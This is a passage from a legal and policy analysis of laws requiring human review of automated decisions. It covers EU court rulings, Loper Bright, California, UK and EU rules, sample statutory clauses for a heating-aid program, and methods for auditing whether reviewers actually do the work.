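The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different kind of nominal involvement in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost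 always led to a refusal.

Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection. The lender could say that an employee made the decision but be unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA could explain the score but deny making any decision. The ruling closes this gap without requiring proof of what the employee was thinking. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, a court can treat the score as the decision based on that pattern. The bank could avoid this result if other facts, such as a new job, regularly led its staff to change the outcome. The ruling sets no percentage, so national courts have to judge how heavily a lender must rely on a score for it to count as the decision.

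In February 2025 the Court of Justice made the evidence easier to get. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but the firm could explain how different data would have changed her result. If it considered something a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

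### Who reads the statute after *Loper Bright*

Before an American court asks whether a person did what a law requires, it may have to decide whether the law requires a person at all. Under *Chevron* (1984), if a federal statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept it since.

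This could stop an agency from reinterpreting a statute to allow AI. Suppose the Agriculture Department issued a memo allowing software to approve SNAP applications on its own. The statute's merit clause is arguably ambiguous about whether a state must use employees. Under *Chevron*, the department might have won by showing that its new reading was reasonable. A court would now ask whether that reading was the best one, and the department's long insistence on human decisions would count against the new reading.

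But *Loper Bright* also means that courts don't have to defer to agencies that insist on a person. A state that wanted software to approve applications could ask a court to reject the department's present reading. If the state won, the result would also be harder to undo. Under *Brand X*, a 2005 ruling, an agency could sometimes replace a court's reading of an ambiguous statute with its own, but that option depended on *Chevron*. If a federal appeals court now held that software may certify applicants, a later administration couldn't reverse the ruling with a new regulation. Congress would have to amend the law, or a court with the power to overrule the decision would have to act. Such a holding would bind lower courts in the region, unlike the passage on algorithms that the Ninth Circuit deleted in *Lenz*.

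The outcome also depends on how Congress wrote the law. Some statutes give an agency the power to define a term or to decide what is "appropriate". Under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect that choice by Congress, so the agency could still accept AI if it stayed within that power and gave good reasons. *Loper Bright* concerns federal statutes. States have their own rules on deference, and the *Kisor* test still governs federal agencies' readings of their own regulations.

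Two other rulings give companies more chances to challenge a requirement. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing over a federal regulation starts when the regulation injures the plaintiff. A college that opens in 2028 could therefore challenge the 2020 definition of an instructor as "an individual", although it would still have to persuade a court that Congress meant something broader. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted faxes received online, the Supreme Court ruled that trial judges in private lawsuits don't have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's interpretation of the robocall and junk-fax law. A trial judge can therefore disagree with the commission's 2024 ruling that AI voices are "artificial".

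### The evidence and who could get it

The most useful evidence in these cases was usually about the reviewer's work, and people obtained it in very different ways.

| Case | What suggested that the involvement was nominal | How the evidence came out |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* | The Secretary accepted 180 findings written by his staff | He testified, before the Supreme Court disapproved of such questioning |
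| *Nielsen* | Three seconds per account, no access to files and a flat fee | The debtor's lawyers questioned Dickerson |
| GMAC affidavits | Up to about 10,000 documents a month | Homeowners' lawyers questioned Stephan |
| Uber | No proof of qualified reviewers or conversations with drivers | The drivers sued, and Uber's explanation fell short |
| SCHUFA | Poor scores almost always led to refusals | The referring court made the finding |
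| Cigna | An alleged average of 1.2 seconds per claim | Journalists obtained internal records |

Bradbury had an advantage over Nielsen because the lender had sued her. A defendant doesn't need standing to question the other side's evidence. Someone sued by a debt collector can likewise ask what the lawyer who signed the complaint knew about the debt. But few do. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, where data were available, more than 70 percent of debt-collection lawsuits ended in a judgment for the collector because the debtor didn't respond.

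Public enforcers can sue without showing that they were injured. In 2014 the CFPB sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. Even if he had worked 2,000 hours a year and done nothing else, he would have had less than two minutes for each lawsuit. The firm agreed to pay $3.1 million. But an agency may stop pursuing such cases when its leadership changes, and the people affected can't force it to bring one.

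In the Cigna lawsuit, each patient needed to show that the software had handled her own claim. Three of the six patients could not, despite ProPublica's evidence about the system as a whole. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have made more progress, because the court ordered the company to produce staff records that could reveal pressure no single patient's file would show.

In Europe, people can complain to a data protection authority without proving that they lost money, and they can ask a company whether it made an automated decision about them. These rights help someone like the Austrian phone customer, whose loss was too small to justify an ordinary lawsuit. But if the company answers that an employee made the decision, that person has to persuade a regulator or court to test the answer, as the Uber drivers did.

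Computerized review could make such tests easier. Dickerson had to estimate his own speed, whereas approval software can record which documents a reviewer opened, how long she spent and what she changed. But a company may not keep those records, and in the United States its general duty to preserve evidence starts only when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A patient who learns two years after a denial that software wrote it may find that the company has deleted the logs.

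## What wording keeps a human-involvement rule meaningful?

A strong rule names a natural person, specifies what she must examine before the decision takes effect, and gives her the power to change the result. It also lets someone outside the organization check that she did the work. None of the five main legal models does all of this. The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest, but most member states missed the December 2026 deadline for putting it into national law.

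### California and Britain define when a person counts

California's new privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the regulations' three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, "review and analyze" it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

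The test doesn't require a business to involve anyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Updates to the CCPA Regulations* (2026), a business that lets the technology decide must notify people beforehand, give them information about it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It has until January 1, 2027, to comply. A lender whose reviewer passes the test avoids all three duties, so it has a reason to overstate her role.

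An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), would have made that harder because it also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, such as a credit score that a loan officer mainly relied on. After public comments, the agency narrowed the definition to simplify compliance and align the rules with those of other jurisdictions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

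Critics replied that "even glancing involvement" by a person would now exempt a business, and asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to comments, rejects the change as unnecessary because analyzing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". This reading of "analyze" is sensible and would exclude a five-second approval, but it isn't in the regulation itself. Like the Education Department's statement on AI tutors, it will protect people only if courts and later officials accept it.

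Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations listing what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Its rules on automated decisions have fully applied since February 5, 2026.

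A minister could use this power to declare that approving fifty refusals with one click does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Both houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations, so the change would be more open than one made in an FAQ. But Parliament can't amend such regulations and rarely rejects them.

The British test also matters less than the old one did. Most organizations may now leave significant decisions entirely to software if they inform people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For the intelligence services, the Act requires only "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer can satisfy this wording without ever taking that opportunity, so Parliament has in effect accepted nominal involvement.

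LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for British local government, advises that review be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture. A council that follows this advice does more than the Act's wording clearly requires.

### The EU's three models

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. *Article 14* requires the builder to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

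*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts too much of the responsibility for automation bias on builders and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause it. That responsibility is also hard to enforce. A reviewer can understand automation bias and still follow the machine because she has twenty seconds for each file.

The Act is much stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. An organization using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 60 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only 36 percent. But if they tend to accept the same false matches because the people look alike, the second check may add almost nothing. National or EU law can waive the two-person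 rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore keep using hiring software it bought in 2026 without ever having to meet Article 14.

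If an online platform removes someone's post or suspends her account, the Digital Services Act gives her at least six months to complain to the platform. The platform must decide her complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". That rules out a system with no people, but "supervision" is weak because one employee might supervise software that decides 10,000 complaints a week.

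The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company needs enough staff to oversee its automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Workers are entitled to written reasons for decisions about their accounts and can ask for a review, which the company must answer within two weeks.

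| Model | What the person must do | Power to change the result | Time or staffing | Protection for reviewers who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California regulations | Review and analyze the output and other relevant information | Yes | Implied, in the agency's view | No |
| UK Act | Take part in a "meaningful" way | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act | Monitor the system and interpret its output | Yes | "Necessary support" | No |
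| Digital Services Act | Supervise decisions on complaints | The platform must reverse wrong decisions, but the Act doesn't say who can order it | Not specified | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Decide whether to suspend or close an account | Yes | Sufficient staff | Yes |

The directive still has a gap because it doesn't list what the person must examine before closing an account. A team like Uber's in Kraków could quickly approve the software's choices and claim to have made the decisions itself. The Amsterdam court examined whether such a claim was true, but only after drivers sued.

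### Early evidence on compliance

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, but the Platform Work Directive has barely begun to operate. A directive tells EU countries what laws to pass, and a courier usually can't enforce it against a private company until her country has passed them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported on December 1 that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. By the deadline on December 2, the total was four, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026).

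Companies preparing for the AI Act often have little evidence of human oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an account of firms that present an organizational chart as proof. A chart can show that a reviewer exists and whom she reports to, but not whether she has ever opened a file.

The Digital Services Act has applied to all online platforms since February 2024. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Meta disputed the finding. Even a conscientious reviewer can do little in such a system, because she has only the information the software had.

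A New York City law requires employers to publish a bias audit of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, but employers judge for themselves whether their software qualifies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since some may have used no such software or decided that theirs wasn't covered. California businesses will make a similar judgment about their own human reviewers. The California Privacy Protection Agency says businesses can't "self-certify" their way out of the rules, but outsiders will have trouble checking those judgments.

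### Redrafting a weak sentence

Suppose a state program helps people pay their heating bills, and its law provides that "Denials shall be subject to human review." Software recommends most of the denials. An employee costs the state $50 an hour and works 1,500 hours a year. These figures are invented to illustrate what each improvement might cost.

> (1) A denial takes effect only after a natural person has decided to deny the application. Reducing the amount requested, or closing an application as incomplete, is a denial.

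"Subject to" could mean that someone reviews a denial if the applicant complains, or checks a small sample months later. The new wording requires a person to decide every time, before the applicant loses anything. It also stops the software from repeatedly requesting another payslip until the applicant gives up. These requirements delay decisions and add work. If the program refuses 8,000 applications outright each year and closes another 4,000 as incomplete, the second sentence raises the number of cases a person must decide from 8,000 to 12,000.

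> (2) An automated system cannot make this decision, and a person does not make it by approving in advance the rules or settings that a system applies. A system may gather, organize and summarize evidence.

This no-substitution clause is useful even after "natural person", because a rule about which people may decide doesn't always restrict software, as Cigna's case showed. It also defeats the argument that an official who approved the program once has decided every case, and it prevents an agency from accepting the software by publishing an FAQ. However, it also excludes any future system that decides better than the employees do, unless the legislature amends the law. Without the clause's last sentence, a court might read it to forbid software from even sorting the documents.

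> (3) Before deciding, the person shall examine the application, the evidence for the ground of denial, and any evidence the applicant has identified in support of the claim. A summary produced by an automated system is not enough.

Under this clause, which is the most expensive, the employee can't approve a line of text that reads "income too high". At 15 minutes per case, 12,000 cases take 3,000 hours, which requires two full-time employees and costs $150,000 a year.

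In California, businesses objected that nobody could review every piece of "relevant" information, and the agency replied that its rule doesn't require reviewers to read all of it. The draft deals with the same problem by requiring reviewers to check the evidence that bears on the reason for denial. If the reason is income, the reviewer can go straight to the payslips in a 200-page file. She still needs access to the whole file, because the software may have missed a relevant page.

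> (4) The person may approve the application, in whole or in part, without anyone else's permission.

Without this clause, the agency could let a reviewer confirm a denial with one click but require a two-page form and a manager's signature to reverse it. Giving reviewers this independence makes decisions less consistent, and some reviewers will approve people who don't qualify. The agency can limit this by checking a sample of approvals afterward.

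> (5) The agency shall train reviewers in the program's rules and the system's known errors, and shall give each reviewer no more cases than she can decide as subsection (3) requires.

A manager who assigns 300 files a morning would now be breaking the law, and a reviewer could cite the clause when she asks for fewer. A fixed minimum of 15 minutes would be easier to enforce, but a simple case may need four minutes and a complicated one forty, so reviewers would leave easy files open until the time was up.

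The clause will also lengthen the queue in January, when applications peak, unless the agency hires more people. A family without heating can't wait for a careful review, so the legislature should add a deadline after which the agency pays temporarily, even though the agency won't get all of that money back.

> (6) No one may penalize or reward a reviewer for how often she agrees with the system.

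Part of this idea comes from the Platform Work Directive. The clause would stop an agency from investigating only cases where a reviewer disagrees, as Nevada planned to do, or from setting a target like the one naviHealth's managers reportedly used. It would also make it harder to discipline a reviewer who approves everyone to avoid arguments. The agency could still act on her mistakes if it examined her agreements and disagreements at the same rate.

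> (7) The person shall state the ground for the denial and identify the evidence for it. The agency shall give the applicant that statement. For five years, the agency shall keep a record of the system's recommendation, the documents the person opened, the time she spent and any change she made.

If the applicant sues, the agency can no longer claim that an employee decided the case and then say it has deleted the logs. Writing the statement might take five minutes per case, which could add up to 1,000 hours and $50,000 a year. Software can draft a convincing explanation, so the reviewer should have to cite a specific document, which the applicant can check. Keeping the logs also amounts to close surveillance of the staff, and a manager could use them to push people to work faster.

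> (8) An auditor independent of the agency shall test a sample of denials every year and publish the results. If the agency breaches subsections (1) to (4), it shall pay the benefit until it makes a new decision that complies. The applicant may enforce this duty in court without proving that she was eligible.

This clause gives someone a reason and a right to enforce the other clauses. Without it, the agency could argue that a careful reviewer would have denied the application anyway. An audit of 300 files at half an hour each would take 150 hours and cost $7,500. The agency will sometimes have to pay people who don't qualify, and lawyers will argue about minor breaches. Limiting the remedy to breaches of the first four subsections keeps an applicant from winning because of a missing timestamp. A state legislature can usually let its own courts hear such claims, even where a federal court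 would require proof of injury.

The whole draft requires about 4,150 hours a year, or $17 per denial, not counting the extra payments and lawsuits. Approving each denial in five seconds would cost about 7 cents. Spending $17 may be reasonable when a family could lose a $600 heating grant, but not when someone is asking for a $20 fee waiver. If a legislature stopped after the no-substitution clause to save money, it would guarantee applicants little more than a signature.

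### How to test compliance

The logs make it easy to measure minutes per case. Very short times are strong evidence that human involvement is nominal, but long times are weak evidence of real review, since a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. An auditor should look at the whole distribution as well as the average, because an average of ten minutes could come from 90 cases that took 20 seconds each and ten that took 97 minutes each.

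Reversal rates are harder to interpret. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 percent of the denials it recommends. A good reviewer who catches 60 percent of those errors and wrongly reverses 1 percent of the correct denials will reverse about 4 percent of all recommended denials. A reviewer who reads nothing and reverses every twenty-fifth denial will also reverse 4 percent. A legislature that set a minimum reversal rate would encourage the second kind of reviewer. A rate near zero doesn't prove neglect either, because the software may be very accurate.

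Comparing how often reviewers reverse decisions is more useful if the agency assigns cases at random. Suppose most reviewers reverse 4 percent of their cases and one has reversed none of her last 100. A reviewer with the usual rate would have a run like that less than 2 percent of the time. That would justify looking at her files, though in an office with many reviewers, someone will occasionally have such a run by chance.

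The Digital Services Act already requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints and the median time they take to decide a complaint. But that time can include days in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the complaint.

An auditor can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting files in which the software wrongly recommends denial and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security agencies similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. The auditor should also add files with correct recommendations to find out how often reviewers reverse those.

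A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 69 percent. The errors must also resemble the software's real ones. A reviewer may easily spot an income of $9 million but miss a payslip that belongs to the applicant's brother. The auditor should choose the errors, because the agency would be tempted to make them obvious. The files should be fictional, or the auditor should stop them before any letter goes out.

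An auditor can also hide the software's recommendation in a random half of the cases. If reviewers approve 15 percent of applications when they can't see the recommendation to deny, but only 4 percent when they can, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. The test doesn't show which decisions are right, but it can be used even when people disagree about the right answer.

### Adapting the draft to other kinds of contact

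Other human-contact requirements need the same parts, but the act that the law describes has to change.

| Requirement | Weak wording | Stronger wording | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction in a course | "Students shall have access to an instructor" | A natural person qualified in the subject shall read and comment on at least two pieces of each student's work | Compare a sample of comments with the work |
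| Supervision of an AI system in a clinic | "A clinician shall supervise the system" | A named clinician shall be able to stop any session, shall answer alerts within two minutes, and shall supervise no more sessions than that allows | Unannounced false alerts |
| Consultation | "The agency shall consider all comments" | An official with relevant expertise shall read every comment that offers evidence against the proposal, and the agency shall answer that evidence | Invented technical objections in a copy of the comments |
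| Customer contact | "Customers may speak to a representative" | A natural person shall correct the problem, or pass it to a named employee who must answer within two days | Test callers with a realistic billing error |

The no-substitution clause has to fit the task. A college should be able to offer a chatbot in addition to an instructor, so the clause should only keep the chatbot's comments from counting toward the two comments the law requires. The federal definition of an instructor already excludes software, but it leaves open how much of each student's work the instructor must read.

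In the clinic, software may flag problems, but the clinician should also look at some sessions that it did not flag.

In consultations, an expert required to read all 40,000 comments personally would waste most of that time on form letters. The stronger wording protects the retired engineer with the brake tests, provided someone checks that the software found his comment. In customer service, California's AB 1609 already requires a natural person, but it doesn't require that she have the power to help. A company could reasonably refuse to let every employee issue refunds, so the draft lets her pass the problem on, but only to someone who has to answer.

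### The case against detailed rules

Detailed rules become outdated as technology changes. Medicare's phrase "present in the office suite" made sense until doctors could supervise by video. The heating draft could have the same problem, because its record of "documents the person opened" covers only evidence that comes in documents. A future reviewer might instead listen to an interview or ask an AI system questions about it.

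The legislature can reduce this risk by putting the lasting duties in the statute and leaving sample sizes, log formats and deadlines to regulations that the agency must review every few years. But officials can also weaken regulations more easily than statutes, so the legislature should keep the power to decide who counts as the person and what she has to examine.

Detailed rules also encourage box-ticking. After a year, the program might have 12,000 statements of reasons that all use the same sentence. Managers may care more about complete logs than about correct decisions, and good reviewers may spend time documenting their work instead of reviewing cases. The California agency avoided some of this by choosing a "performance-based standard", which can fit a bank, a landlord or a hospital. But under such a standard, neither a business nor an applicant knows how much analysis is enough until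 the agency or a court decides.

This objection is strongest against duties that someone can meet by producing a record. It is weaker against testing reviewers with planted errors, since a reviewer can't catch a mistake by filling in a form. A short rule backed by serious testing would probably protect people better than a long, untested one.

### Outcome standards and review on request

A legislature could regulate results instead of requiring a human reviewer. It might require that no more than 1 percent of denials be wrong and let the agency choose how to achieve that. An auditor who found no errors in 300 randomly chosen denials could be about 95 percent confident that the agency had met the standard. The audit would take about 150 hours a year, compared with 4,000 for having people decide every denial and write reasons. If the legislature cares only about accuracy, it would be hard to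 find a better rule.

But 1 percent of 12,000 denials is still 120 people, and a low average error rate doesn't help them. The errors might also fall mostly on one group, such as applicants with irregular pay, so the auditor would need a larger sample to check each group separately. An outcome standard also doesn't let applicants explain their circumstances to a person, and it doesn't work well where the right answer is in dispute.

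Review on request is a compromise. Under California's final regulations, a business doesn't have to let people opt out if it meets the conditions for offering them an appeal to a human reviewer. In the heating program, if 5 percent of the people denied help asked for a review, reviewers could spend an hour on each of those 600 cases for $30,000 a year. Applicants who appeal can also supply facts that the software didn't have.

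The other 11,400 people would get no review. Some would accept a correct denial, but others might not understand the letter or have time to appeal. The legislature could require a plain statement of reasons and let people request a review by telephone. It could also require a person to decide the most serious cases even when nobody requests a review, and have the auditor check denials that nobody appealed. The Platform Work Directive requires both a human decision to close an account and a review afterward if the worker asks for one.

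### A duty to decide openly

Many laws that require a person are decades old, and no legislature will redraft them all. It could instead pass one general law that covers every such requirement in the state:

> No agency may treat an automated system as meeting a requirement for a person unless the agency has published the proposal and supporting evidence, answered public comments, and adopted a regulation that expires after three years.

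This wording stays useful as AI changes because it doesn't depend on how the technology works. If an AI system becomes better than people at some task, the agency can present the evidence and allow the system to do it. The parole department from the earlier example could still accept a chatbot as "contact", but it would have to tell parolees and the public first, and defend the choice again three years later. For decisions as important as a denial of heating, the legislature could keep the stricter no-substitution clause, so that only the legislature could allow AI to replace a person.

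The general law wouldn't stop nominal involvement, because an agency with a reviewer who signs everything can claim that a person still meets the requirement. It also wouldn't cover an agency that ignores software doing the required person's job. The legislature could require an agency that learns of this to either object or propose a regulation within 180 days.

Openness also depends on officials admitting what they use. A 2023 California law requires the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use. The latest list is the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The department relies on agencies to report their own systems. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the first inventory listed no systems, although the state's unemployment agency had used software to score claims for fraud.
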